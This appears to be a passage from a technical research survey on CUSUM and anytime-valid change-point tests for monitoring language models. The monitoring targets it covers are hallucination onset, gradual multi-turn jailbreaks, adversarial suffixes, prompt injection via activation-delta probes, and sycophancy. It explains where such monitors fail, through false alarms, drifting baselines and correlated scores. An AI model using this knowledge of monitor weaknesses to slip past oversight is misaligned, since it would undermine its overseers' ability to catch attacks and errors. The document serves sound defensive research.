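Some change-point methods work only on a finished sequence. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for tokens at which GPT-3.5's likely final answer changed abruptly in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They had the model complete each answer many times from every token, then measured how far the distribution of final answers had moved from its starting point. Their method uses outputs rather than hidden states and suits the study of finished answers. A monitor that might have to interrupt the model needs a test that runs as the model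 generates.

### Deriving CUSUM

The evidence that a single score $x$ provides for a change is its log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

This is positive if the score is more probable after the change than before it. For independent scores the ratios add up, so if the change came just before observation $j$, the total evidence after $n$ observations is $\ell(x_j) + \dots + \ell(x_n)$. Nobody knows $j$, so the test uses whichever starting point gives the largest total, or zero if every total is negative. The best starting point after a new score is either the previous best one or a fresh start, which gives the recursion

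$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\big), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The test raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a level $b$. E. S. Page introduced this test, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. On average, $\ell$ is negative before the change and positive after it, so the sum stays near zero and then climbs. Resetting the sum at zero keeps it from falling far below zero during a long normal period, which would delay a later alarm. If the scores are independent and both distributions are known, CUSUM essentially minimises the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

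Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the change raises the mean by $\delta$. Then $\ell(x) = \delta(x - \delta/2)$. For a rise of one standard deviation this is $x - 0.5$, so the test subtracts 0.5 from every score before adding it to the sum. The amount subtracted is the slack. With a slack of 0.5 and an alarm level of 2.5, seven scores give:

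| Observation | Score | Score minus slack | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The alarm comes at the seventh score, although no single score exceeds 2. The sum was last at zero after the third score, which suggests that the change began at the fourth. A threshold of 1 on single scores would have raised an alarm at the fourth score, but 16% of normal scores exceed 1, so it would also give a false alarm about every six observations. CUSUM at this level gives a false alarm about every 70 observations, by a standard approximation for independent scores.

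The choice of slack strongly affects how often CUSUM raises false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs CUSUM along the prompt to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker has optimised to get past a model's safety training. The scores are token entropies, which are computed from the model's output and measure how uncertain it is about each next token. The main experiments use a slack of zero. Normal scores then have no downward pull on the sum, so it wanders upwards by chance, and the mean time to a false alarm grows roughly with the square of the alarm level instead of exponentially. A slack of zero may be acceptable for short prompts and an alarm level tuned on real data, but it would be a poor choice for a monitor that runs for thousands of tokens.

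### How quickly could any test react?

After a change, each observation adds on average

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \int f_1(x) \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\, dx$$

to the evidence. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the later distribution can be told from the earlier one. It is zero if the two are identical. If the mean time to a false alarm must be at least $\gamma$ observations, the classical lower bound on the average delay is approximately

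$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

where the logarithm is the natural one. Roughly, the test needs $\log \gamma$ units of evidence to make false alarms that rare, and it collects $D$ units per observation.

If the scores follow a bell curve and their mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. With a shift of one standard deviation and a mean of 1,000 observations between false alarms, the bound is $6.91/0.5$, or about 14 observations. The bound becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. At this setting, CUSUM's average delay is closer to 10 observations, so 14 is a rough estimate of the delay, not a strict minimum.

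The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift of half a standard deviation would take about 55 observations. The longest conversations in which Lu and colleagues tracked the Assistant Axis had 15 turns, so a monitor with one reading per turn could detect a shift of one standard deviation only near the end, if at all. Monitoring by turn therefore requires either a score that separates the two conditions by much more than one standard deviation or accepting more frequent false alarms. Reading every token provides many more observations, but neighbouring tokens give overlapping evidence.

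### The onset of a hallucination

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied this theory within single answers, to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the first hallucinated token. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages, meaning those that were made up or unsupported. The test set had 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained a hallucination.

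The input was 33 numbers per token: statistics of the text, estimates of whether other text supported the claim, and the probabilities the model had given its words. These are output scores, with no hidden states from the language model and no differences between them. Itkin set every detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average:

| Detector | Average delay for onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
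|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, so it can accumulate evidence without an explicit sum. Itkin describes it as a learned CUSUM. Improving the score for each token helped much more than improving how the scores were added up. Of the reduction from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens, replacing the linear score with a non-linear one accounted for 12.9, and adding CUSUM to that score accounted for 4.5. The remaining 1.9 was within the noise.

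The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets, and those may have been the easy ones, so the comparison of speeds is less impressive than it looks. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the answer, the average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. They were this long partly because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught 19% of onsets when it was allowed one false alarm per 50 tokens and 32% when it was allowed one per 200. A stricter threshold would not normally catch more onsets, but it leaves fewer answers in which a false alarm goes off before the onset.

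Even the middle setting would be hard to use in practice. It raises one false alarm per 100 tokens, and answers averaged about 120 tokens, so a clean answer would trigger more than one false alarm on average. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean answers would require a per-token rate about a hundred times lower.

Itkin estimated the divergence between correct and hallucinated tokens at about 3.5, which gives a lower bound on the detection delay of $\log(100)/3.5$, or 1.3 tokens. No detector came close to this bound, and the best one extracted only 0.78 units of evidence per token. The 33 features differed more in their spread than in their averages, and compressing them into one score lost most of the difference. The divergence estimate is probably too optimistic because it treats successive tokens as independent.

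The recurrent network's state has 64 numbers (this is the detector's state, not the language model's). A test for a shift in any direction among them had a delay of 18.1 tokens, compared with 11.5 for the single score, because noise in so many dimensions forces the threshold up. Testing a whole activation delta at once may have the same problem, since a language model's activation has thousands of dimensions. Projecting the delta onto a well-chosen direction loses information, but it also removes much of the noise.

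### Risk that builds up across turns

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful request gradually. Before each reply, it takes the hidden state at layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B and measures it along five directions associated with refusal. It then adds 64 learned features and turns the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. It does not subtract one turn's hidden state from another's.

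If $r_t$ is the risk at turn $t$, the running sum is

$$G_t = \max\Big(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ is the average of the log-odds term in harmless conversations. An alarm follows when $G_t$ reaches a threshold. If the sum is high but still below the threshold, a small separate network simulates three more turns, eight times with messages typical of attacks and eight times with harmless ones. SafeDream also raises an alarm if the simulated attacks increase the sum much more than the harmless messages do.

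On three collections of attacks, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. The researchers counted the model as complying at the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judged harmful. The best competing method gave 0.31 to 0.55 turns of warning. Conversations in the main collection averaged about five turns, so one turn's notice is useful.

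But the lead depends heavily on what counts as compliance. If a reply counts when any one classifier flags it as harmful, the average lead in the main collection falls from 1.11 to −1.53 turns, which means the alarm came, on average, about a turn and a half after the first such reply. SafeDream's alarms still came earlier than those of the other methods by this definition.

Removing parts of the system on the same collection shows what CUSUM contributed:

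| Version | Lead in turns | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated turns | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |

Without CUSUM, the alarms came earlier and caught more attacks, but there were many more false alarms. This is the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms. A higher threshold on single turns might have had a similar effect to CUSUM, and the published comparison doesn't hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so it can't show that accumulating the scores is better. In the last row, removing the simulation increased the false alarms, even though the simulation can only add alarms at a given threshold, so the thresholds or the trained risk score must have changed too.

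Subtracting the harmless average also means that harmless turns don't lower the sum on average, as with a slack of zero. This probably matters little over five turns, but over fifty the sum could reach the threshold by chance in a conversation where nothing was wrong. Setting $\kappa$ midway between the harmless and harmful averages would be safer, and Itkin sets the slack that way.

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, to make sure the system responded to the course of a conversation rather than its subject. When they shuffled the turns, the AUC for telling attacks from harmless conversations fell from 0.908 to 0.633, so the order matters. However, the attacks came from other systems, so a difference in writing style could help the detector. The evidence on single turns is inconsistent. A classifier that processed each turn separately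 had an AUC of 0.517, near chance, but a version of SafeDream that the researchers describe as reduced to single-turn classification caught 83.0% of attacks with 9.8% false alarms.

### Stopping when an answer has settled

The same test can detect a welcome change. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) wanted reasoning models to stop once they had effectively reached an answer. After each reasoning step, they prompted the model to answer immediately and measured the entropy of that answer. Entropy usually stayed high for a while and then dropped sharply, about a third of the way through on easy problems and just over halfway on hard ones. Their CUSUM, which takes an output score as its input, adds up evidence for the drop using distributions estimated from 100 earlier runs.

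Across three models and three sets of problems, stopping at the alarm reduced the average number of tokens by about 10% and accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. Two other early-stopping methods reached accuracies of 59.8% and 58.7%. A false alarm here only cuts off some useful reasoning, so fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable. Interrupting a user with an unfounded security warning is usually worse.

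### Testing the change from token to token

None of these three systems runs CUSUM on differences between hidden states. The most obvious measure to try is the length of the change in hidden state from one generated token to the next. Furuya and Tanimura computed this length at every layer and averaged it over the whole answer, giving more weight to layers that changed the token's vector most. They used the average to predict whether the answer was correct. Correct answers from reasoning models tended to have larger changes.

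The measure predicted correct answers moderately well. On 500 maths problems, its AUC for Qwen3 8B was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for treating shorter answers as more likely to be correct. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 0.69 and 0.71. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, they were 0.56 and 0.79. In the small reasoning model examined in detail, the measure differed between correct and incorrect answers mainly near the end, so a running test on it might have little to detect until most of the answer was written.

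There is a more general problem with running CUSUM on changes between neighbouring readings. Suppose that a state's projection onto some direction is 0 for three tokens and then 2 for the next four. With the slack and alarm level from the worked example, CUSUM on the projections themselves reaches 1.5 and then 3.0, so it raises an alarm at the second shifted token. The changes between neighbouring tokens are 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their sum reaches 1.5 once and then falls back to zero, with no alarm. Subtraction has turned a lasting shift into a single spike, and CUSUM is designed for shifts that last. Token-to-token change is better suited to detecting that the state has started to move around more, which is a different event. (Adding up signed changes without a reset, as the activation-velocity score does, just recovers the difference between the first and latest states.)

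Subtracting the same earlier state from every later one preserves a lasting shift, but any error in that reference reading then appears in every difference. If the reference is 0.8 standard deviations below normal, every difference will be 0.8 too high. With a slack of 0.5, the sum then gains 0.3 per reading on average even though nothing has changed. If readings follow a bell curve, 31% of single reference readings are more than 0.5 standard deviations below normal, which is low enough to cause this upward drift. Averaging several readings taken before the document or conversation, or using a larger slack, would reduce the problem.

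### When scores depend on one another

The textbook results assume that scores before the change are independent. Scores from a language model rarely are, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and many detectors smooth their output. If the four high scores in the worked example had come from overlapping windows of text, they could all reflect one unusual phrase, and CUSUM would have counted that phrase four times.

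*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives a correction for the retrospective version of the test, which compares the averages before and after each possible change time. If $\rho_h$ is the correlation between scores $h$ steps apart, dependence multiplies the variance of the test statistic by about

$$1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \rho_h$$

and the threshold should rise by the square root of this factor. The difficulty is estimating the factor from limited data. In Itkin's experiment, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94 and the factor was about 22, so a retrospective threshold would have to be 4.7 times higher.

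In the running version, the threshold may need to rise by about the full factor. Itkin found that raising it made false alarms rarer at only about one twenty-second of the rate expected for independent scores. The standard formula for dependent scores then predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, compared with 5.9 for independent ones. The actual delay was 11.5 tokens, because the alarms usually came before the correlation between scores had faded, and neither formula applies well over so few tokens. A theoretical threshold can therefore be far too low when scores are dependent, but the standard correction can greatly overestimate the delay. Counting false alarms on long stretches of harmless text, as Itkin did, is more reliable than either formula.

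Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy scores depend on one another but argue that this does little harm. They cite a proof that CUSUM-type tests remain consistent under fairly weak conditions, and point out that the drop in entropy is large compared with the ordinary fluctuations. This is a good reason to expect the test to find the drop, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold will still give the stated rate of false alarms. Consistency only means that the test gets the right answer given enough data.

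Another option is to model how the scores depend on each other. CUSUM can use the probability of each score given all the earlier ones, and Xie and colleagues describe conditions under which this version is still close to optimal when false alarms are rare. In simulations, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017, *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*) found that CUSUM performed well when each score depended on the previous one, although some changes in the strength of that dependence were much harder to detect than others.

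For correlated scores like these, one can predict each score from the previous one and test the prediction errors, which avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly. But once the scores shift, the predictions shift too, which hides most of the change. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.94, the first error after a shift contains the whole shift, but each later error contains only 6% of it. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) tested a method based on such errors and found that it took longer to detect shifts when neighbouring scores were positively correlated. Ordinary CUSUM also had difficulty.

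### When normal behaviour moves

Change-point tests also assume that normal scores keep the same distribution until the change. In a conversation they don't, because the model's internal state varies with the user's latest message and its subject. A harmless change of subject changes the distribution of scores, so a test that works correctly should raise an alarm, even though that alarm is useless to someone looking for an attack.

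Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that these data are adaptive, because each of the model's outputs influences the user's next prompt. Xie recommends sequential alarms for deployed systems, with scores based first on the observable history of prompts, responses and feedback. Hidden states would be an optional refinement, since they are specific to one model and often inaccessible. This is sensible for an outside auditor, but someone who runs the model can record both the history and the hidden states.

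The best protection against a moving baseline is probably a score that harmless variation barely affects. A change-point test can't filter out harmless changes by itself, because the scores don't show which changes are harmless.

### When nobody knows what the change will look like

CUSUM also needs $f_1$, the distribution after the change, which a defender doesn't know in advance. For a simple rise in the average, one can set the slack to half the smallest shift worth detecting, and larger shifts will still raise an alarm. A more flexible test uses either the best-fitting of many possible later distributions or a weighted average of them all. Xie and colleagues point out that such tests usually have to go back over earlier scores at every step. Limiting them to a recent window saves computation, but the right window length depends on the size of the shift, which is also unknown.

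A trained classifier can supply the statistic for CUSUM without a formula for either distribution. If it learns from enough data, with equal numbers of normal and changed examples, its log-odds approach the log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM requires. With unequal numbers, the log-odds are off by a constant, which adjusting the slack can correct. Itkin's recurrent network is based on this idea, and SafeDream's risk scores have a similar role. In Itkin's experiment, CUSUM with bell curves fitted to the 33 features took about 41 tokens to detect the change, much longer than the learned versions.

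Learning the ratio removes the need to assume that the later distribution is known, but it still requires assuming that future attacks will resemble past ones. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that SafeDream may need retraining for new families of attack, and all their experiments use one language model.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm even when the scores are simple. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated such a test after every observation in streams of scores from AI systems that grade other models' answers. The test gave false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other.

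Anytime-valid tests are designed for continuous checking. In the version that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes, a verifier scores a model's partial answer after each step. The test divides the probability of all the scores so far in a failed run by their probability in a successful run. This ratio starts at 1, and in a successful run its expected value stays at 1, like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An alarm at a ratio of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off during a successful run, however long the run lasts and however often anyone checks.

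The scores don't have to be independent, because the ratio uses the probability of the whole sequence. In practice, those probabilities are estimates from past runs, so the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over the choice of calibration data. The inputs here are verifier scores, but the same construction would work with projections of hidden states.

A long normal period drives the ratio far below 1, so a later change takes longer to detect because the ratio must first recover. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new test at every observation and adding up the results. If nothing has changed, each test has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected total when the alarm goes off is at most the expected number of observations up to that point. An alarm set to go off at a total of 1,000 therefore takes at least 1,000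 observations on average when there is no change. The proof doesn't require independent observations or an exact specification of the distribution after the change.

Their example uses the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average was originally no better than a one-point loss. The test detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. A monitor could make similarly weak assumptions about a projection.

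A test of averages like this one doesn't require independent scores, but under normal conditions the expected value of each score must stay below the stated limit, given everything that came before. A long-run average below the limit is not enough. Strongly correlated scores can break this condition without any real change, because after one high score the next is likely to be high too. The designer would then have to raise the limit, which makes small shifts harder to detect, or model the dependence.

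*Who Drifted* compared an anytime-valid test, which needed no calibration data, with a relative of CUSUM that used a calibrated threshold. The anytime-valid test kept false alarms within its limit and detected every kind of drift the study tried, while the CUSUM relative missed the subtlest one. The scores came from repeatedly grading a fixed set of reference items, so normal behaviour was unusually stable. A monitor could get similar stability by asking the model the same few questions at intervals and testing its states at those points, instead of after whatever the user happened to write.

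An anytime-valid guarantee applies only to the scores. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM-like rule to decide when a small model should redo part of its reasoning, notes that a controller can be useful without a formal guarantee and that a test with one can still miss errors of meaning. If the definition of normal leaves out harmless changes of subject, an anytime-valid test will flag them as reliably as it flags an attack.

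## What does subtraction add to the later state alone, or to the text?

A detector can score well on activation deltas even if the subtraction adds nothing. A probe on the later state alone might do as well with one fewer reading, and a classifier that reads only the text might do as well without access to the model. A delta monitor should beat both on the same data, but published results rarely allow the comparison.

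### When subtraction reduces noise

Take one fixed direction, and let $a$ be the later state's projection onto it and $b$ the earlier state's. The delta's projection is $a - b$. Among documents of one kind, such as clean ones, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(a - b) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two projections and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If both have the same variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes $2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. With a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, subtraction reduces the variance to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, it increases the variance to 1.4.

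An injected instruction can't affect a reading taken before the document. If clean and poisoned documents come with the same mix of user tasks, subtracting the earlier reading $b$ from the later reading $a$ therefore changes the noise but not the average gap between clean and poisoned documents. Suppose that gap is 1.5 standard deviations, and both readings are normally distributed with the same spread. The later reading alone then has an AUC of 0.856. Subtraction raises this to 0.953 if the correlation between the two readings is 0.8 and lowers it to 0.815 if the correlation is 0.3.

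The two readings correlate because some things affect both, mainly the user's task. The document adds variation to the later reading only, so in practice $\sigma_a$ is probably larger than $\sigma_b$. The general condition is $\rho > \sigma_b / 2\sigma_a$, so a larger $\sigma_a$ makes it easier to meet. If the earlier reading varies half as much as the later one, a correlation above 0.25 is enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't report this correlation for TaskTracker, so we can't tell from their paper whether subtraction helped.

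In some applications it can't make any difference to a linear probe. If an email assistant always starts from the same instruction, the earlier state is the same every time. Subtracting it moves every score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking and the AUC exactly as they were. For the same reason, a delta probe ranks two documents read under the same task just as it would if it applied its weights to the later states. Subtraction only affects comparisons between documents read under different tasks. (This doesn't apply to the length of a delta, which has no learned weights and would mean little without the subtraction.)

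### Giving a probe both states

A probe doesn't have to choose between the later state and the difference. It can take both states as input and learn separate weights for each:

$$z = u \cdot h^{\text{after}} + v \cdot h^{\text{before}} + c$$

Setting $v = -u$ gives a delta probe, and setting $v = 0$ gives a probe on the later state alone. The combined probe can therefore represent either one, and its best fit to the training data can't be worse than theirs. It can also subtract only part of the earlier state. In the example with equal variances, the best fraction to subtract equals the correlation:

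| Score | AUC at correlation 0.8 | AUC at correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Later state alone | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Later minus earlier | 0.953 | 0.815 |
| Later minus the best fraction of earlier | 0.961 | 0.867 |

Subtraction gives a linear probe no information that it couldn't get from the two states together. It adds the assumption that the earlier state should count exactly as much as the later one, but with the opposite sign. This assumption can help when training data are scarce, because a probe trained on both states has twice as many weights and could fit chance patterns in the training set. Scarcity wasn't a problem for TaskTracker, which did nearly as well with 5% of its training data.

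A better reason to subtract is that users may ask for things the training data didn't include. A probe on the later state alone might mistake an unusual task for an injected one. Abdelnabi and colleagues use the state after the user's task as an anchor for a similar reason, since they don't assume a fixed list of possible tasks. Subtracting that earlier state removes the user's task, whatever it is, if the task contributes about the same amount to both states. But a long document between the task and the closing text may well reduce the task's contribution to the later state, in which case full subtraction removes too much.

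They also suggest that the comparison makes attacks harder to design, because an attacker who may not know the user's task needs an attack that works for any task. I doubt that subtraction adds much of this difficulty. The later state also depends on the user's task, so an attacker trying to fool a probe on that state alone would face almost the same problem.

### The missing comparison

TaskTracker's main tables don't include a probe on the later state alone, and neither does the test without the closing template. No other published experiment seems to fill this gap. *AlignSentinel* (2026) compares its own injection detector with a classifier it trains on activation differences, but comparing two whole detectors can't isolate the effect of subtraction.

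TaskTracker's released data would make it easy to compare a probe on the later state alone with one on the difference, and there is some reason to expect subtraction to add little. Each poisoned training example has a clean counterpart with the same user task and document. Reacting to the task therefore wouldn't help a probe on the later state during training, and the probe could learn to ignore most of the variation that subtraction removes.

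Kale and Vishwanath show that matched training data can improve a later-state probe without any subtraction. Their baseline used only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for injection probes, in which the harmless examples come from other moments of attacked conversations. They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. On this test, the standard later-state probe had a median AUC of 0.87 in applications it had trained on. Changing how the classifier was fitted raised the median to 0.92, and adding clean twins and harmless text in the attack's formatting to the training data raised it to 0.98.

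In applications that were new to the probe, the improvement was only from 0.90 to 0.92. Subtraction might be most useful in such applications, since it removes part of the new setting directly, whether or not the probe has learned to ignore it. But even a perfect subtraction of the earlier conversation would leave the length of the new text in the delta, and length was a useful clue in these experiments.

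What a detector measures can matter more than whether it subtracts. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors that use a single pass, with no earlier state. They tested each on 2,000 injection attempts and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format, and gave separate AUCs for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed:

| What the detector measures | Qwen3.6 35B, succeeded | Qwen3.6 35B, failed | Gemma 4 26B, succeeded | Gemma 4 26B, failed |
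|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text, from the final token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure to an injection in the latest tool result | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| How far the state resembles that for system instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Loss of attention to the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

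The first two detectors were better at finding failed attacks, while the other three were better at finding successful ones. The attention score comes closest to what is needed to monitor behaviour, and it already measures a kind of departure from the user's task within one pass. Some of the successful attacks were rewritten versions of attacks that had failed, including 234 of the 569 on Gemma, so the two groups may differ in wording as well as outcome.

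### What the words already reveal

The usual text baseline is a logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases, with more weight given to those that are rare across the collection (a scheme called TF-IDF). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common label. This is a sensible minimum, although a stronger text classifier might find more in the text than word counts can.

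On TaskTracker's main test set, the delta probe had an AUC of 0.996, only slightly above the 0.988 of Prompt Shields, a proprietary text classifier from Microsoft. However, neither Prompt Shields nor Prompt Guard was trained on TaskTracker's training data. A word-count classifier trained on that data would show more clearly what the activations contributed.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a text classifier on the same matched data as their probe. The classifier was at least as good as the probe at separating AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts, but worse at catching attacks without special formatting. In new applications, which of the two caught more of the attacks that had fooled the agent depended on how the threshold was set. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the text classifier caught 38% and the probe 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's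 own traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%.

Sycophancy can also be visible in the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a text classifier on the models' responses. For Gemma 3 12B, the classifier's AUCs on two datasets were 0.97 and 0.91, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe's. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 0.88 and 0.84, or 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe's.

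*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model decides to act or hold back, reports that probes outperform a classifier trained on the input text modestly before the model reasons and substantially afterwards. This is some evidence that a later state contains information about the decision that an earlier one lacks. But the reasoning is also text, so a fairer comparison for the later probe would be a classifier that reads both the input and the reasoning.

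### Better than the words, level with the output probabilities

A probe can outperform a baseline that uses only the text and still add little to what the model's output already shows. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tested whether irrelevant details affect a model's confidence in physics answers. In one problem, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s, and the prompt also gives the laboratory's floor area, which has no effect on the object's kinetic energy of 36 joules. Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer in all four versions of the problem, but changing the area from 10 to 80 square metres reduced the log-probability of that answer by 1.03.

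The researchers made 155 sets of four such prompts and used algebra software to check that the changed detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a set sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5, which divides the probability by about 1.65. Half of the 140 sets labelled for Qwen met this definition. A probe then tried to predict sensitivity from the state at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions:

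| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 |

The probe scored 0.11 higher than the words alone, which suggests that the model's processing adds information. But its lead over the uncertainty baseline, which uses only the output probabilities from the same pass, was 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), so the two are statistically indistinguishable on 135 sets of prompts. At a 10% false-positive rate, the uncertainty baseline also missed fewer sensitive sets than the probe (64% against 71%). The probe's score may be slightly inflated because it is the best from 28 layers.

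Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with the easiest signal to compute that could plausibly explain its accuracy, using the same resampled data for both. For a delta, that signal could be the change in output probabilities between the two passes. Their main probe averages states instead of subtracting them. In a separate test on a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a probe on the spread of states across the four versions had an AUC of 0.703, but they don't report the AUC for a single state from that model.

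### Errors detectable from the first step

The gap between activations and text was wider for mathematical reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a written solution would reach the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, a probe on the state after the first reasoning step had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier on the text of that step. The model's ratings of its own confidence were similar for wrong and correct solutions, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5.

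The first-step figure comes from only 89 problems, with a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840. The comparison with text may also be unfair, because the hidden state can carry information from the question, including how hard it is, while the text classifier reads only the first step. As a partial check for the effect of difficulty, the researchers compared several solutions to the same problem, and wrong ones still had higher error scores on average. That check doesn't appear to have used first-step states, so it can't show how much of the early signal reflects difficulty.

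The paper's headline AUC of 0.95 for complete solutions comes from a different set of 200 problems. On the 89 problems, the complete solution gave an AUC of 0.800, barely more than the first step. A delta is a poor choice when the earlier state already contains the information one wants. In the 3B model, the gap in error scores between wrong and correct solutions was widest at the first step, at 0.41, so the change from that step to a later one would show only how far the gap had narrowed. In the 7B model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38, so subtracting the first score would preserve most of it.

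Yuan and colleagues call the signal diagnostic, not causal, because four attempts to use it to improve the answers had little success:

- Removing the error direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the 3B model an accuracy of 62%. Taking the most common answer gave 75%.
- Asking the model to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only when the answer was known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
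- Replacing states in a wrong solution with states from a correct one reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the two equally reduced it to zero.

These results don't quite establish that the signal has no causal role. Inserting a state from another solution can disrupt the model for many reasons, so a broken output doesn't show what the error direction does. In a variant that only subtracted this direction, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%, though that could reflect just two more correct answers out of 15. Either way, the signal only has to predict errors to be useful as an alarm.

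### Does the monitor need the original run?

Any information that activations contain and the text doesn't might exist only in the run that produced the behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using a label very close to what a delta monitor should predict. They ran a model with and without a hint from the user, or an instruction injected into a tool result, and the label recorded whether the hint or instruction changed the answer. The monitor received only the run that included it.

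Their monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on after the conversation ends. It can draw on the model's stored states for the whole conversation without altering them, and it answers a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" The researchers trained one monitor on the original states and others on states from altered versions of the same conversation. On moral questions with a user's hint, the average AUCs across four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters were in these ranges:

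| What the monitor received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same conversation after an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words packed into one user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased input | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the original run's preference between the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |

The original run consistently helped, but its advantage over the best altered version was at most 0.014. This advantage was often larger for examples where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint had made a difference. The model's preference between the two answers was much less reliable for those examples, with an AUC up to 0.275 lower than for the rest.

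This is fairly reassuring for TaskTracker, whose readings don't come from the run that answers the user. It also suggests that someone without access to the original run could recover most of the signal by feeding the transcript to the same model again. The experiments used one-word answers with reasoning switched off, so the original run may matter more for long tasks.

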